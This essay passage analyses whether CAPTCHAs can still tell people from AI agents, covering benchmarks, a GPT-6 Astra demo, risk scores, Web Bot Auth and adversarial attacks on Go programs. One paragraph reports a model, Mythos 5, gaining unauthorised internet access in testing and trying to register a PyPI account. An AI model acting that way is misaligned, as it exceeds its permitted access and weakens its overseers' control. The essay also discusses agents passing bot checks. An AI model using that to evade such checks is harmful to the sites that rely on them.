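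*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) reports an even lower machine score on strings of letters and digits made of keyboard symbols. None of the models tested read any of the 500 strings correctly, though the best got roughly half of the characters right by one measure of similarity. Chong states that most people can read such strings, but that it is unclear how long the test will remain hard for machines.

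More generally, *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026) describes current models as good at working out what a picture means but weaker at locating a point precisely or rotating a shape mentally. This resembles the results on BabyVision and ActiveVision, where models scored far below people on comparing shapes and following lines.

### Two reports from September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI Labs showed GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a web game of mock CAPTCHAs by Neal Agarwal. *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the early levels are familiar tasks such as picking out images and reading text. Later ones include parking a car, searching a crowded picture and keeping to a rhythm.

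As is common in vendor demonstrations, the video did not disclose the full setup, so Astra may have had information about the page's structure as well as the picture on the screen. The number of earlier runs is also unknown. Players can work out some levels by trial and error, so an agent can finish without being right on the first try every time. If each level allowed only one try, an agent that was right 95% of the time would complete all 48 levels in only about 9% of its runs (0.95⁴⁸).

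The game is also a poor test of tasks that humans find easy. One reader reported being stuck on the fourth level in a comment under a blog post about the game, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). Zheng considers OpenAI's published test results better evidence. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

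In the same month, Anthropic reported an incident that seemed to suggest the opposite. Its Mythos 5 model had gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing. According to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), the model tried to register an account on PyPI, an index of Python software, and met a CAPTCHA where it had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. In an account that Schneier quotes, the model kept going over the same images without settling on one until the puzzle expired. At one point it also failed to recognise that the puzzle had opened in a new window.

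The two reports don't contradict each other, although Schneier compared them and found it hard to know what to believe. They concern different models, different puzzles and probably different ways of connecting a model to a browser. Together they suggest that by September 2026 a leading model could do many such tasks, while another could still fail at a simple comparison of shapes. But each report describes a single case, and neither gives a success rate. GPT-6 Astra's results on new puzzles from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, with a disclosed setup and several tries at each puzzle, would be much more informative.

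### From puzzles to risk scores and signatures

While researchers were designing harder pictures, the largest vendors moved away from them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives a website a score for how risky a visit looks, and the website decides how to respond. Google has not published the full model or all its inputs. Even the older image-grid version was only partly a test of vision. Plesner and colleagues found in 2024 that it depended heavily on cookies and browsing history, and that people and programs had to solve about the same number of grids.

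Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, runs small checks inside the visitor's browser and then issues a token. The website's server must confirm the token within 300 seconds, and each token works only once. Other signs of automation can make a token invalid even after the browser has completed the checks. This description comes from Cloudflare itself, and outsiders can't easily measure how many people such a system turns away or how many programs it lets in.

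A model that solves every picture could still fail these checks, because a server can examine network connections and earlier requests that never appear on the screen. But Zheng expects these signals to weaken too. An agent running in an ordinary copy of Chrome has most of the technical features of a person's browser.

Another approach is to identify the program that is visiting. Many people now send agents to look up flights or fill in forms, and a website may want to admit these agents. Under a Cloudflare scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs each request with a private cryptographic key, and Cloudflare checks the signature with the matching public key. Better vision doesn't help a program forge a signature. But the signature proves only which agent sent the request, so it can't show that a visitor is human.

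Ways of proving that a visitor is human without a puzzle also have problems. Chong discusses anonymous tokens that certify that a visitor is a person, and notes that people could pass them on to their agents. Accounts are a burden for casual visitors, and payment shuts out people who can't pay. Puzzles were never fully reliable either, because spammers can pay people to solve them. The vendors' change of approach is some evidence that they no longer trust a gap between human and machine vision, although they also had a commercial reason to stop annoying visitors.

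### The imitation argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that no one can prove a CAPTCHA secure for all time. People can pass the test using their brains, so if the brain works as a kind of program, a program that passes already exists. A designer can therefore show only that such a program is hard to write.

The argument assumes that human sight is a physical process and that a computer can imitate it closely enough. Most scientists would probably accept both assumptions, but neither limits how long the imitation can take or how much it can cost. A simulation that needed a year for each image would meet both assumptions but be too slow to pass a CAPTCHA.

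The conclusion seems sound for fixed items and for fresh items of the same kind. A good enough imitation of a person would do about as well on them as the person does. The conclusion is weaker for items found by a new search. Someone with full access to a simulated brain could follow its gradients and might find pictures that this copy gets wrong and most people get right. Even a perfect copy of one person could then have such a gap, because the standard is what people in general see.

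### Puzzles that supply their own training data

A more practical argument is that a CAPTCHA must generate and grade its own puzzles, so the same program can produce any number of examples with correct answers for a model to train on. Chong concludes that if people can label a task at scale, it is "inevitable" that models can learn it.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *CaptchaArena*. They built 50,000 automatically graded puzzles of the 20 types in *Open CaptchaWorld* and trained a small model (9 billion weights) on some of them. Its success rate on 4,000 new puzzles rose from 11.4% to 71.7%. Larger models from the same family did no better than the small one had before training, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Two people scored 94.1% on the same puzzles.

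Much of the improvement came from the model learning to submit its answers. Before training, it submitted an answer to only 20.5% of the puzzles. It already scored 56.6% on the four types that submit answers automatically, but almost zero on the other 16. The 60-point rise is therefore good evidence that generated puzzles can teach a model to pass this kind of test, but weaker evidence that they taught it to see better. Four of the 20 types account for about three-fifths of the remaining gap between the model and people.

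The argument applies to new puzzles of a known kind. It assumes that the training puzzles closely resemble the test puzzles, that the automatic grading is correct, and that the model can learn the skill. It applies much less to new kinds of puzzle. *CaptchaArena* notes that models trained on an earlier collection improved on new types overall but got worse on some.

An unlimited supply of labelled examples does not guarantee that a network will succeed, so "inevitable" is also too strong. Adversarial training has such a supply too, yet the best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked test images. This is because an attacker searches for whatever the finished network still gets wrong, whereas a CAPTCHA generator keeps drawing new puzzles from the same source.

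### The advantage of moving last

The main argument that visual gaps will last concerns this order of events. A developer fixes a model, and then someone looks for its errors. Suppose there are only two possible models and two images. Model A fails on the first image and model B on the second. If the attacker has to choose an image first, the developer can pick the model that gets it right. If the developer chooses first, the attacker can always pick an image that the model gets wrong. In general, if L(θ, x) is the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x, then

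max over x of (min over θ of L(θ, x)) ≤ min over θ of (max over x of L(θ, x)).

The attacker commits first on the left and moves last on the right, so moving last can only help the attacker.

The game of Go provides an example outside vision. KataGo, a leading open program, plays far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

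In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo against the trick: training on positions from earlier attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. The broken defences against adversarial examples also helped against known attacks but failed against new ones.

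This argument assumes that the finished model still makes errors and that someone can find them with reasonable effort. Moving last does not help against a program that makes no errors. No search will find a win against perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a certified image classifier has no errors to find on the images its proof covers, as long as the changes to them stay within the certified budget. Both assumptions have held so far for Go and for ordinary image classifiers.

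The argument applies only to items found by a new search. KataGo kept beating people in ordinary games while it lost to the attackers. Likewise, a vision model can do well on every fixed and fresh test while a new search still finds errors.

A CAPTCHA designer who tests new types of puzzle on current models and keeps those the models fail, as Liu and colleagues did, has the advantage on the day of release. Once the puzzles are public, attackers can train models on them and gain the advantage themselves. A website could try to regain it by changing its puzzle types constantly, but it would have to find each new type and check that people can solve it, and visitors would have to learn new rules each time. If designers reported how many candidate types they discarded for each one that worked, the trend would show whether the supply of such puzzles is running out.
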